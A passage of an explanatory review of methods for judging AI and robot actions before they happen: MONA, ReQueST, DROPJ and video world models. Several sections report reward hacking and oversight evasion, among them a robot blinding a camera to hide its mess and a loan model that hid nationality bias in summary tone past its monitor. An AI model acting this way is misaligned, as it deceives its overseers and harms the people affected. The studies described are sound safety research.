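where the numerator contains the gap between the largest and smallest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 50 steps leaves a possible error of about 5% of that gap. Stopping after 10 steps leaves a possible error of more than three times the gap, enough to reverse many comparisons. A simulated clip that ends as the robot sets a tea towel down beside a lit burner could easily be too short.

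### Why a good outcome can be the wrong thing to reward

Hindsight feedback works in the shop because buyers find out whether the television has the resolution they need, and the chatbot cannot change that. A policy that acts over many steps may be able to alter the check itself. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way that the designers would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) are most worried about the kind that takes several steps, where an early action makes it possible for a later one to collect the reward.

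For example, a cleaning robot might turn a camera away and then sweep broken glass under a rug. The evaluator sees a spotless floor and gives 10 points. Cleaning up properly takes longer and leaves a few visible specks, so it earns 6. Turning the camera gets −1, since the evaluator sees no use in it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for the whole sequence, so hiding the glass earns 9 points in total, more than the 6 for cleaning it up, and the robot learns to turn the camera. Judging in hindsight makes this problem worse, because the floor looks cleaner than it would after a proper cleanup.

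MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, breaks the link between the two steps. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the first of these quantities, and MONA the action that maximises the second:

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

The first contains the rewards for all later steps up to the end, T. The second contains only the immediate reward, r^I, and an approval reward, r^A, which is the evaluator's forecast of how useful the action will be. Under the second, turning the camera earns −1 and leaving it alone earns 0. The 10 points for the spotless floor count only toward the sweeping step, not the decision about the camera.

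The policy can still learn long plans, but only if the evaluator understands why each step is useful. Approval can come from a person, a reward model or a lengthy research project, so long as it does not depend on observing the action's outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. For example, a robot that learned to say "I am moving the camera to avoid glare" might get approval it would otherwise be denied, and MONA would not prevent this.

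#### The loan experiment

The clearest comparison with hindsight comes from an experiment in which a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarised each application, and a second model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone, earning 1 point if the decision matched the recorded answer and −1 if not.

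The team rigged the recorded answers so that every Welsh applicant was accepted and every English applicant was rejected. The answers matched the applicant's finances in 70% of cases, so the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, which should have been impossible. It had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants and then reject applicants with negative summaries, and the monitor almost never detected this. When the team changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

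The result is stronger evidence about short-sighted training than about good forecasts. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it encouraged mentions of nationality, but the results barely changed. The important change seems to have been that the reward for the final decision no longer shaped the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried something close to simulated hindsight. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The hidden signals came back as the policy learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, so nationality again affected who got a loan.

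This is consistent with the shopping result. In the shop, the chatbot's false claims changed people's beliefs, and the simulated outcome corrected those beliefs. In the loan task, nobody held a false belief about the outcome. The decision matched the recorded answer, but that answer was a bad measure of what the designers wanted. Keeping the world model away from the policy's output protects against false claims but not against a bad measure. If shoppers had judged their televisions only by how they looked on delivery day, a chatbot trained with hindsight could have learned to sell good-looking televisions with the wrong resolution.

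In their discussion of RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues regard flattering a user as a one-step reward hack, and would rather address it by helping people judge single answers more accurately. They think this approach is safer for future systems much more capable than people. But hindsight is the better-supported remedy for the chatbots in the shopping experiment, which misled people within a single conversation.

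### The price of relying on forecasts

A policy that gets credit only for steps its evaluator understands will miss good plans that the evaluator doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An evaluator would have marked the move down, so a policy trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

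A policy trained with MONA can still perform well. If the approval reward equals the value that an expert could obtain from the resulting state, the policy will do at least as well as the expert. It may do better, because it can pick the best action at each step while the expert sometimes doesn't. If the approval reward came from perfect forecasts of the best possible play, the policy would be optimal. Poor forecasts reduce performance. This was tested in a simulated grid called Camera Dropbox, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn extra reward by first blocking a camera. When approval was noisy, the agent had to plan over more steps to succeed reliably, but planning too far ahead led it to block the camera again. In early 2025, the team thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead.

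*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with approval from a trained model instead of a perfect forecast. In data released by the original team, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath trained two classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and rewarded the agent with the difference between their outputs. The best resulting agent never hacked but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

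That zero is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely push one box is unlikely to discover how to block a camera and push two. Heath acknowledges this, and longer training could restore either the intended behaviour or the hacking. The work doesn't show how accurate a learned forecast must be for MONA to be useful, and a robot's evaluator would supply forecasts far less accurate than the perfect ones in the grid.

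### When the action cannot be undone

Real hindsight can still teach other robots after an irreversible action, but only foresight and simulated hindsight can prevent the harm. MONA offers less protection here than it might appear to, because it deals with schemes that need several steps, and a robot can drop a patient in one. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to cause unacceptable harm on its own. A robot lifting someone out of bed could stop for approval after sliding its arms underneath and again after taking some of the weight. But at some point the person leaves the mattress, and the evaluator has to judge that step correctly in advance.

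Simulated hindsight would help by showing the evaluator a fall they had not expected. But the world model's independence from the policy, which made the method work for chatbots, is harder to achieve with robots. Developers can hide a chatbot's sales talk from the world model, but they cannot hide a robot's action, because the world model has to simulate it. They can hide the policy's explanation of the action and any forecast of its result. They can also keep the world model frozen, or separate from the policy, so that training one does not alter the other. Even then, training will favour actions whose simulated outcomes are better than the real ones would be, so the world model's accuracy matters much more than it did for chatbots. Rewarding a predictor for accuracy may also create problems.

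It should be possible to combine the two methods by training each action only on its own approval, as in MONA, and letting the evaluator watch a simulation before giving it. The safety of this approach depends largely on how the simulation continues after the action. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by safety, and they put simulations in which the AI system finishes the task near the bottom, because the policy would again get credit for its own later schemes. They rank simulations in which the evaluator finishes the task as somewhat safer. For the lifting robot, this would mean simulating the first part of the lift and then having a nurse take over. The robot would earn approval for leaving the patient in a position from which a person could finish safely, and would lose approval for any lift that only a robot could complete, even a good one.

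## How can people judge actions that are only simulated?

Developers need a world model of the place where a robot will work to show evaluators what the robot would do without letting it act. They train the world model on recordings of safe behaviour, often with a person controlling the robot. The world model then simulates actions that nobody has carried out, including dangerous ones, and evaluators score or compare the resulting rollouts. Developers train a reward model on these judgements. The robot acts only after this training, choosing actions that the reward model scores highly.

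Suppose a robot has to carry plates past the top of a staircase. With this procedure, the evaluator can give a low rating to a simulated fall before any plates break, and compare two routes from the same starting position. But the recordings must show enough of the landing for the world model to learn that the floor ends.

### Choosing what to show

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) describe this procedure in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), is meant for cases where an evaluator can recognise unsafe states but developers cannot list them in advance.

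ReQueST starts by training a world model to generate plausible starting states and predict what follows from each action. In the experiments, the model learned from random actions, which were not necessarily safe. Records of past failures or safe demonstrations by experts could replace them. One world model can be used for many tasks in the same environment.

The evaluator labels each step of a rollout as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the predicted reward for a step is

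$$\hat{R} = \sum_{c} p(c)\,R_c$$

where p(c) is the networks' average probability for label c, and R_c is a fixed reward for that label. Suppose a good step earns 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that is 80% likely to be good and 5% likely to be unsafe scores 0.3. If those chances change to 75% and 10%, the score falls to −0.25.

The best rollout to show would be the one whose labels most improve the final policy, but finding it would mean working out how the policy would change after every possible rollout. ReQueST instead searches for four kinds of rollout:

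- **Uncertain rollouts**, on which the networks disagree most. If one network gives a 90% chance that a step is unsafe and another gives 10%, the evaluator's label will correct at least one of them.
- **Rollouts with very high predicted reward.** A policy that seeks reward will head for these states, so mistakes here do the most damage. If the reward model overrates holding a plate just above the rack, the evaluator can correct it before the robot starts work.
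- **Rollouts with very low predicted reward.** Recordings of careful behaviour contain few accidents. These rollouts supply more examples and let the evaluator check that the reward model has learned what is dangerous.
- **Novel rollouts**, which differ as much as possible from those already labelled. They help most at the start, when disagreement between the networks is a poor guide to what they have yet to learn.

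After each round, the networks train on the new labels and the search begins again. The evaluator can stop once the highest-scoring rollouts look good and the lowest-scoring ones look bad.

An unrestricted search could produce nonsense, such as a car that jumps across the map. ReQueST therefore looks for the rollout τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J measures how well the rollout serves one of the four aims, p is its probability under the world model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. Suppose a bizarre rollout has J = 10 and log p = −8, while an ordinary one has J = 6 and log p = −1. With λ = 0, the search picks the bizarre rollout. With λ = 1, the totals are 2 and 5, so it picks the ordinary one. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when every rollout had to follow the world model's predictions.

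The clearest result came from a navigation task on a flat map. The agent practised in the corner beside its goal, but in the test it started in the opposite corner, near a trap. Two comparison methods collected labels only from places the agent reached during practice, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST could collect labels from any point on the map, so it learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues deliberately arranged the map so that practice would miss the trap, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. The evaluator was also a program that labelled every step by the true rules, so no person could misread a blurred image.

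### Human evaluators at a cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors. The "real" environment was itself a simulation, a first-person arena where an agent collects three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off. In the dangerous-blocks version, the agent must not touch two blocks, because the distance between them sets the reward the environment sends.

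Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring while trying to stay safe, and produced about 10 million frames for the world model. Judging took another 10 person-hours, beginning with reward sketches of 500 rollouts of random actions. Each sketch was a curve that was positive and rising when the agent approached an apple, and negative when it came near an edge or a block. A reward model trained on these sketches guided the search for 200 more rollouts to sketch, half with very high predicted reward and half with very low.

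The agent then used both models to plan. It sampled 128 random action sequences, simulated 100 steps of each, and chose the one with the highest predicted reward. After carrying out the first 50 actions, it planned again.

In the cliff-edge arena, this agent collected about two of the three apples. An agent that moved at random collected about one and fell in roughly half of its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true reward learned to collect all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring.

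In the dangerous-blocks arena, the standard algorithm learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at the maximum, so looking for apples could not increase it. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task, because its reward came from the sketches rather than the blocks. That agent still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

The sketches rewarded the agent for being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. The team therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward dropped suddenly from high to near zero, a sign that the agent had eaten the apple. With simple labels of good, unsafe and neutral, the agent did much worse than with sketches and barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random rollouts showed the agent eating an apple, so there were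 very few examples of success.

The world model took 94% of the person-hours. Adding sketches beyond about 250 didn't help, but the world model's predictions kept improving with more recordings. Robots would probably need even more recordings, since a kitchen contains many more kinds of objects than apples and blocks.

The team also removed every recording that contained an accident, retrained the world model, and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one, probably because contractors gave lower scores to positions near the edge, so the agent could learn to keep away without an example of a fall.

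Some situations turn from safe to unsafe almost instantly. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. They suggest recording dropped plastic cups instead, although a world model trained on those recordings might well wrongly predict that porcelain would also bounce.

### Letting the evaluator drive

ReQueST's search takes a lot of computation between rounds of labelling, and the evaluator must stay available throughout. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, have a person generate the rollouts instead. In their method, DROPJ, the person uses the arrow keys to drive a car inside the world model for a few minutes, making some mistakes on purpose. They then watch pairs of short clips from the drive and say whether each clip is safe. If both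 clips are safe, they pick the better one.

Each answer becomes a target probability, μ, that the first clip is better. If only the first clip is safe, μ might be 1, whereas a preference for the first of two safe clips might give 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, matches a target of 0.75. No finite difference matches a target of 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores, and safety counts for more than speed.

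When both clips are unsafe, the basic version sets μ to 0.5, so the evaluator cannot say that touching the kerb is better than crossing a field. Another version ranks several dangers, so the evaluator can prefer a clip where the car drives on the grass to one where it hits another car.

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ with real users in two versions of a car-racing game. Having a person generate the rollouts greatly reduced computation and sometimes improved the driving. Comparisons worked much better than other kinds of feedback. Asking about safety could make the car safer in the ways users cared about, but sometimes made it slower or less safe in another way.

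Unlike ReQueST, DROPJ does not search for behaviour that the reward model overrates. A person who drives well or makes common mistakes may never produce the unusual manoeuvres that a flawed reward model would score too highly.

### Video world models for real robots

World models trained on large collections of robot video have since made it possible to try these ideas outside games. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first used world models to check and rank candidate actions, and later to train policies. Both uses require the model to predict how the future would differ if the robot acted differently, not just to generate realistic video.

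*DREAMSTEER* (2026) uses a world model to choose actions while the robot is working. The policy generates several action sequences, the world model simulates each, and a vision-language model estimates how far each advances the task. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score. The policy needs no further training.

Other developers use simulated outcomes to build preference pairs for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) samples several action sequences from one scene and uses a world model to predict the result of each. A sequence ranks higher if its predicted result is closer to a target image and its movements are closer to a human demonstrator's.

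This raised the success rate from 56.9% to 70.0% across 13 tasks on a real robot arm, with 10 trials of each. Ranking only by similarity to the demonstrator gave 57.7%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the world model. The best result used a target image from a few steps ahead, while a target image of the finished task gave only 61.5%.

A target image can also leave out part of what people want. In a simulated task, the robot had to move one object near another without hitting obstacles. When the ranking used only the image of the finished task, success fell from 78.7% to 73.9%. Hung and colleagues think the drop occurred because the image did not show that the robot had to avoid obstacles. A person watching the whole rollout could have penalized a collision along the way.

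*World-Gymnast* goes further and trains the policy on groups of eight simulated attempts. It reports tests on a real robot arm, with 50 trials per task. The table compares its results with those of the starting policy, which copied demonstrations, and with those of the same kind of policy after training in a conventional software simulator.

| Task | Starting policy | Software simulator | World model |
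|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The world model helped most with the eggplant tasks, where the starting policy nearly always failed. The software simulator had an advantage because its training included copies of the four test set-ups, while the world model's did not. The comparison is still imperfect because training in the simulator gave partial credit for progress, while training in the world model rewarded only success.

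A further test is closer to the case of a scene that nobody can recreate. The policy practised closing the drawer in the world model, starting from a single image of the test scene, before trying it for real. Success rose from 62% to 100%, though performance on other tasks generally got worse. If there is time before a one-off action, a robot could practise it in the same way, provided the world model can simulate the scene well.

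### Rewinding an attempt

At each decision point in a simulated attempt, *Rollback* saves a record of what has happened so far. The system can restore that record and try another action, even though the real environment cannot be reset.

The process starts with a real attempt. In a tabletop version of curling, for example, the robot might push its second stone too gently and leave it short of the target. Rollback returns to the moment before the push, uses the policy to generate alternative actions, and simulates each to the end. A reward model evaluates whether the shot succeeded. The search then runs more simulations of promising branches and of decisions where different actions seem to lead to different outcomes.

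The value of an action, q, is the share of simulated continuations after it that succeed. Rollback compares this with q_max, the value of the best alternative from the same point, and assigns a grade from 1 to 5:

$$b = \min\!\left(5,\; 1 + \left\lfloor 5\,\frac{q}{q_{\max}} \right\rfloor\right)$$

If one push succeeds in three out of four continuations and another in one out of four, they get grades of 5 and 2. In a harder position, success rates of 30% and 10% would earn the same grades. The difficulty of the position cancels out, as the difficulty of a prompt does in RLHF. The grades then replace RECAP's positive and negative labels in training the policy.

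The table gives success rates on a real robot. RECAP learned from real attempts. The method in the next column, adapted from RISE, used the same world model as Rollback but could not rewind it.

| Task | RECAP | World model without rewinding | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blocks from a Jenga tower | 56.0% | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| Tossing a ball into a bucket | 25.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Tabletop curling | 51.1% | 52.6% | 64.4% |

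Each task had 90 to 150 trials, so any one of these gains over the method without rewinding could be partly luck, but gains of about 11 points on all three tasks are harder to attribute to luck. Rollback also beat the average of three human players at ball tossing (31.5%) and curling (58.4%). Training took eight hours with one robot and 48 high-end graphics processors.

Even with rewinding, training still required real attempts. The robot kept practising throughout training, with people resetting the scene by hand, and the team used those attempts to correct the world model. Without these corrections, success at ball tossing reached only 26.7%. A household robot that gets one attempt at a task could not supply such corrections for that task.

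The restored state also contains only what the cameras and joint sensors recorded. A loose Jenga block and one that bears the tower's weight can look identical. The simulated tower that every branch starts from might therefore differ from the real one.

### When a model replaces the human judge

In these newer systems, an automated judge usually evaluates the simulated outcomes without a person watching them. *World-Gymnast* uses GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from OpenAI. *VLAW* (2026), which improves a policy and its world model in turn, uses a smaller vision-language model with adjustable strictness. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) builds preference pairs inside a simulation of the video game GTA5 and scores the rollouts by automated question answering. In Rollback, the judge learned from robot videos labelled as successes or failures, so human judgement could enter only through those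 labels.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) compares a video of what the robot plans to achieve with a world model's prediction of what the robot's actions would do, instead of using a separate judge of success. This rewards the robot for carrying out its plan, whether or not the plan is good.

The main reason to replace people is that training requires so many judgements. If each batch in *World-Gymnast* contains 20 starting scenes with eight attempts at each, one update of the policy needs 160 judgements. The contractors who judged apple collecting averaged just under a minute per sketch, so at that pace one update would take more than two hours. Marking each attempt as a success or failure would be quicker, but training still requires many updates.

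An automated judge's mistakes can have a large effect on group-based training. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, so the policy should learn nothing from them. If the judge wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.5 and the others about −0.35, so training strongly reinforces a failed action. If a judge wrongly passed 23% of failures and its errors were independent, it would pass at least one failed attempt in 88% of groups where all eight fail.

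The judge's random errors would partly cancel out over many groups. But if it consistently passes one kind of failure, such as a cup that looks upright but is about to tip over, the policy will learn to produce that failure. The gains on real robots suggest that GPT-4o was accurate enough for tasks with drawers and eggplants. Rollback's judge rejected all 40 simulated replays of failed Jenga attempts, although this test could not measure how often it rejects successes.

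People can also judge the simulator itself. *RENEW* (2026) collects human preferences in the usual form but uses them to make the world model more accurate, rather than to define the task. An evaluator doing this for a kitchen robot would need to know how soup moves when a pan stops suddenly, but not how much people would mind a spill.

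## How accurate are the predicted outcomes that people are shown?

An evaluator who watches a generated video instead of a real attempt relies on the video ending the way the real attempt would. Suppose a robot is about to put a mug on a shelf. The video shows the mug standing safely, but the real robot would leave half of the mug's base over the edge, and the mug would fall. The arm, the lighting and the mug may all look right in the video, so even a careful evaluator could approve the action.

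Wan and colleagues call the missing property *outcome preservation*, meaning that a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real execution would. This is separate from image quality. If the real mug would fall, a video that shows it falling preserves the outcome even if the pattern on the mug flickers, while a flawless video of the mug staying on the shelf gets the outcome wrong.

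The evaluator has to judge both whether the robot succeeds in the predicted video and whether a real attempt would end the same way. The second is harder because there is no real attempt to compare with. Some errors are visible, such as a mug that rises although the robot's fingers closed on empty air, but a mug that lands three centimetres from where it would in reality looks normal.

In GigaWorld-1, a project described by Wan and colleagues, annotators give each video a single rating on a four-level scale that covers both task success and fidelity. A single rating is convenient for training an automatic judge, but a low one could mean either that the robot did badly or that the video is unreliable. Developers should train the policy away from the action in the first case and discard the video in the second.

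### Invented successes and missing ones

World models learn mainly from recordings of successful demonstrations, which contain few missed grasps or dropped objects. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can bias the models' generated videos, so that an object rises with the robot's fingers even when the fingers have closed beside it.

The world model DreamTrue gets extra training on movements that nobody recorded. Researchers alter a recorded movement so that the robot's hand ends up somewhere else, then generate a video of the result. Nobody knows what would really have happened, but people can still label visible defects, such as a box hanging in mid-air. A vision-language model learns from these labels to score more videos, and DreamTrue trains on the scores.

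Three annotators checked videos generated for 160 altered movements, without knowing which model had made each one. They found faulty contact between robot and object in 48% of videos before the extra training and 6% after it. A standard video-quality score, measured on recorded movements, barely changed (72.8 before and 72.5 after), so developers who watched only that score would have missed the improvement.

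Li and colleagues also tested whether the generated videos showed the right outcome, since a video with fewer visible defects can still end wrongly. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other, in a physics simulator that recorded whether each attempt succeeded. DreamTrue and an earlier world model, Ctrl-World, each generated a video for all 240 of the resulting action sequences. People then judged whether the robot succeeded in each video, without knowing which world model or policy was used. The team compared the success rates judged from the videos with the simulator's across 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, with ten attempts in each. The average error was 12.92 percentage points for Ctrl-World and 7.08 for DreamTrue.

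*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Many world models receive the robot's movement as numbers and have to learn what those numbers look like on screen. Kim and colleagues instead calculate how the robot would move in an empty scene, draw that movement as a video, and give the video to the world model, which then only has to predict how the surroundings respond. They tested both approaches on 100 attempts from a physics simulator, half of them successful. The AI model GPT-5.4 judged each generated video from 12 frames.

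The table counts the wrong endings in both studies.

| World model | Judge | Real failures shown as successes | Real successes shown as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | People | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 |
| DreamTrue | People | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 |
| Movement given as numbers | GPT-5.4 | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Movement given as a drawing | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

Errors run in both directions. The model that received numbers showed none of the 50 real successes as a success, so an evaluator would have seen 99 failures in 100 videos and had almost nothing to choose between. Drawing the movement instead raised the number of real successes shown as successes to 18. Kim and colleagues note that with numbers the movement was often weak or in the wrong place, so the arm may not have reached the object. The judge, GPT-5.4, may also have missed some successes, since on another set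 of tasks it was right about only 81.6% of videos showing what had actually happened.

DreamTrue showed the wrong outcome in 23 of its 240 videos. Twelve showed a success when the real attempt failed, and 11 showed a failure when it succeeded. These errors nearly cancel when averaged, so the overall success rate was only 0.42 percentage points too high. That small bias is useful for estimating how often a policy succeeds, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to approve one action. When a DreamTrue video showed a success, the real attempt had failed about one time in eight, compared with almost one in four for Ctrl-World.

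Both tests were probably easier than forecasting the result of an action the robot has not taken. The recorded movements came from policies that could see what was happening, so a robot that misses a block may reach for it again, and the second reach is a clue that the first grasp failed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that recorded actions can contain such clues. Proposed movements lack them because the robot has not yet seen their results.

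### Where the video departs from the action

A predicted video can show the wrong outcome because the robot doesn't move as commanded, or because it moves correctly but the objects respond in an impossible way. Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested for these two errors separately in *WorldSimProbe*. They ran six openly available world models on more than 18,000 cases and used three physics simulators for the correct results.

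One block-stacking example shows how a forecast can be right about ordinary movements but wrong about slightly bad ones. The researchers changed the robot's movement by increasing amounts until the stack consistently failed. One world model kept predicting success until the change was about 7 times as large as the one that caused failure in the physics simulator. For another model, the change had to be about 36 times as large. An evaluator comparing a good placement with a slightly off-centre one could therefore have been shown a neat stack for both.

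To test how objects respond, the team replayed the arm movement for picking something up but held the gripper open, so the object should have stayed where it was. On average, the world models passed this test only 38.6% of the time. They did better when the team moved the object out of the robot's path (54.5%) or added a second object that the robot should have ignored (75.0%). Co and colleagues also closely examined 50 errors of this kind, and in all 50 the world model had predicted an interaction that should not have occurred.

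This is compatible with the missing successes that Kim and colleagues found, because a single world model could easily make both errors. The video may show the arm stopping short of a cup that the real arm would lift. It may also show the cup rising even though the gripper is open.

People were much better than an AI judge at noticing when the robot had not followed its commands. Three annotators rated 750 generated videos from 1 to 5, with the correct simulator video beside each one. A third of the videos showed expert movements, and the rest used movements from a half-trained policy or a different task. People accepted 42.2% of the videos with these less familiar movements as following the commands, while the AI judge accepted 91.7%. People and the judge agreed on 88% of the expert videos but only 45% of the others.

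These ratings measured how well the robot followed its commands, not whether it succeeded. The annotators could also compare each forecast with the actual outcome, which nobody can do for an action that was never taken. Without that comparison, they would presumably have caught fewer errors.

### Ranking policies is easier than judging one action

Individually unreliable forecasts can still show which of several policies is better. The strongest evidence comes from a real table-clearing robot. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on 381 hours of recordings from one workspace and used it to assess seven policies. Four put utensils in a bin and rubbish in a trash can, as in the recordings. The other three did the reverse, which was not in the recordings.

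Each policy started from 36 or 37 arrangements of objects, once on the physical robot and once in the world model. Annotators scored real and generated clips in random order, without knowing which were which. For every object, they recorded whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it correctly. This gave three pairs of real and simulated success rates per policy, 21 pairs in total.

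The correlation between the real and simulated rates was 0.929, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.984 for the familiar task and 0.870 for the reversed one. Part of this agreement was easy to achieve, because every policy followed instructions more often than it lifted objects, and lifted objects more often than it placed them. Based on the real rates that Tseng and colleagues publish, a forecast that gave all seven policies the average score on each of these measures would have a correlation of about 0.76. Correlation is also unaffected by some errors, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still score 1.

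Tseng and colleagues checked whether each simulated attempt failed in the same way as the matching real one, which most studies do not do. The type of failure matters because a robot that picks the wrong object needs different training from one that drops the right object. Their world model reproduced the real type of outcome more often than three rival models, both for successes and for all three kinds of failure.

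They also added a check that stops a video once it drifts. The same model can work backwards from the generated frames to estimate what movement would have produced them. If the estimate differs too much from the command, the simulation ends. Without this check, the correlation fell from 0.929 to 0.871. The check should catch an arm that goes the wrong way, but it would probably miss a cup that rises beside a correctly moving gripper.

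The Gemini Robotics team has assessed policies in a simulator built on Google's video model Veo. According to Wan and colleagues, the tests cover ordinary conditions, unfamiliar conditions, and situations designed to bring out unsafe behaviour. A person judges whether the robot succeeds in each generated rollout, so these results also depend on whether the rollouts preserve the real outcomes.

#### Why a better long forecast may pick the wrong system

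Even a fair measure of prediction error can rank systems in the wrong order if the test doesn't match how the robot will work. A robot usually operates under *closed-loop* control, which means it moves a little, looks again and corrects itself. An *open-loop* forecast runs ahead without new observations, so small errors build up.

In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) compared six programs for estimating the position of a simulated wheeled robot as it followed a curved path. The robot measured how far its wheels had turned and occasionally detected a landmark at a known position. They tested the programs under 24 sensing conditions, mostly with the same steering controller. They first measured how far each program's estimate drifted over 20 steps, or two seconds, without landmarks. Then they used each program to guide the robot and measured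 how closely it kept to the path.

The program with the smallest drift in the 20-step test was the wrong choice in 18 of the 24 conditions. When the programs processed a recorded drive that included landmark sightings, the one with the smallest error was the wrong choice in only 5. A program that drifts badly between landmarks may recover well at the next one, but the 20-step test does not measure that recovery.

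Even over 80 steps, the correlation between forecast error and path-following error was 0.90 when the programs could use landmarks at every step, so the length of the forecast was not the problem in itself. With no landmarks, the correlation was 0.32, and the test led to the wrong choice of program in all 24 conditions. A wrong choice after the 20-step test added only about 3 centimetres of tracking error on average, compared with 76 centimetres after the 80-step test.

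The study involved no video world models and did not compare full robot policies, so its percentages are weak evidence about a kitchen robot, though the same mechanism should apply. A long video generated from a fixed list of movements can show a robot missing a cup when the real robot would have noticed the miss and reached again. Tseng and colleagues found some support for this on the familiar task, where their forecasts were slightly better when the policy could react to the generated frames than when it followed a fixed sequence (open-loop). But a robot can't correct anything once it lets go of a glass, so the open-loop forecast is the relevant one in that case.

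### When the outcome that matters is rare

A simulator that is accurate on average can still be poor at predicting the outcome an evaluator most needs to see. Irreversible actions are also the rarest actions in recordings of careful work.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 proposed actions would cause serious harm. The simulator shows harm in 80% of those cases, but it also shows harm in 5% of safe actions. These figures are purely illustrative. If the evaluator sees harm in the video, the chance that the real action would cause harm is

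$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.80}{0.001 \times 0.80 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.016$$

Out of 100,000 actions, 100 would cause harm. The simulator raises an alarm for 80 of them and misses the other 20. It also raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1.6% of its alarms are correct.

This simulator correctly predicts whether an action will cause harm 95% of the time. A simulator that never showed any harm would be right 99.9% of the time, because only 0.1% of actions cause harm, so it would have higher overall accuracy despite being useless. Developers need to report separately how many harmful actions the simulator catches and how many safe actions it wrongly flags.

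The alarms may still be worth acting on. Evaluators who do so would refuse about 62 safe actions for each harm they prevent. That is far too many for a robot stacking plastic bowls, but it could be worthwhile for a robot lifting a patient if a refusal only means calling a nurse. However, evaluators who keep seeing false alarms may start to approve flagged actions without checking them. When the predicted video shows no harm, the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700, which may still be too high for a robot that acts thousands of times a day.

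Running more ordinary tests is a slow way to find out whether a simulator catches 80% of harms or 20%. At this rate of harm, a test of 240 attempts, the size of the DreamTrue comparison, would have about a 21% chance of including even one harmful attempt. The results in *WorldSimProbe* also suggest that an average can hide much worse performance in unusual cases. Co and colleagues trained policies for one task on videos from each of the six world models. The policies succeeded 78% to 89% of the time on ordinary movements, but only 21% to 53% of the time on unusual ones.

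Testers can raise the share of alarms that are correct by deliberately choosing dangerous situations, as in the Veo safety tests. If 1 in 10 of the chosen situations would lead to harm, 64% of the same illustrative simulator's alarms would be correct. Engineers could then check the flagged cases on a real robot, using a dummy or a padded object. But the simulator would still miss one in five harmful outcomes, so a policy that passes every simulated safety test may still cause harm that the simulator failed to predict.

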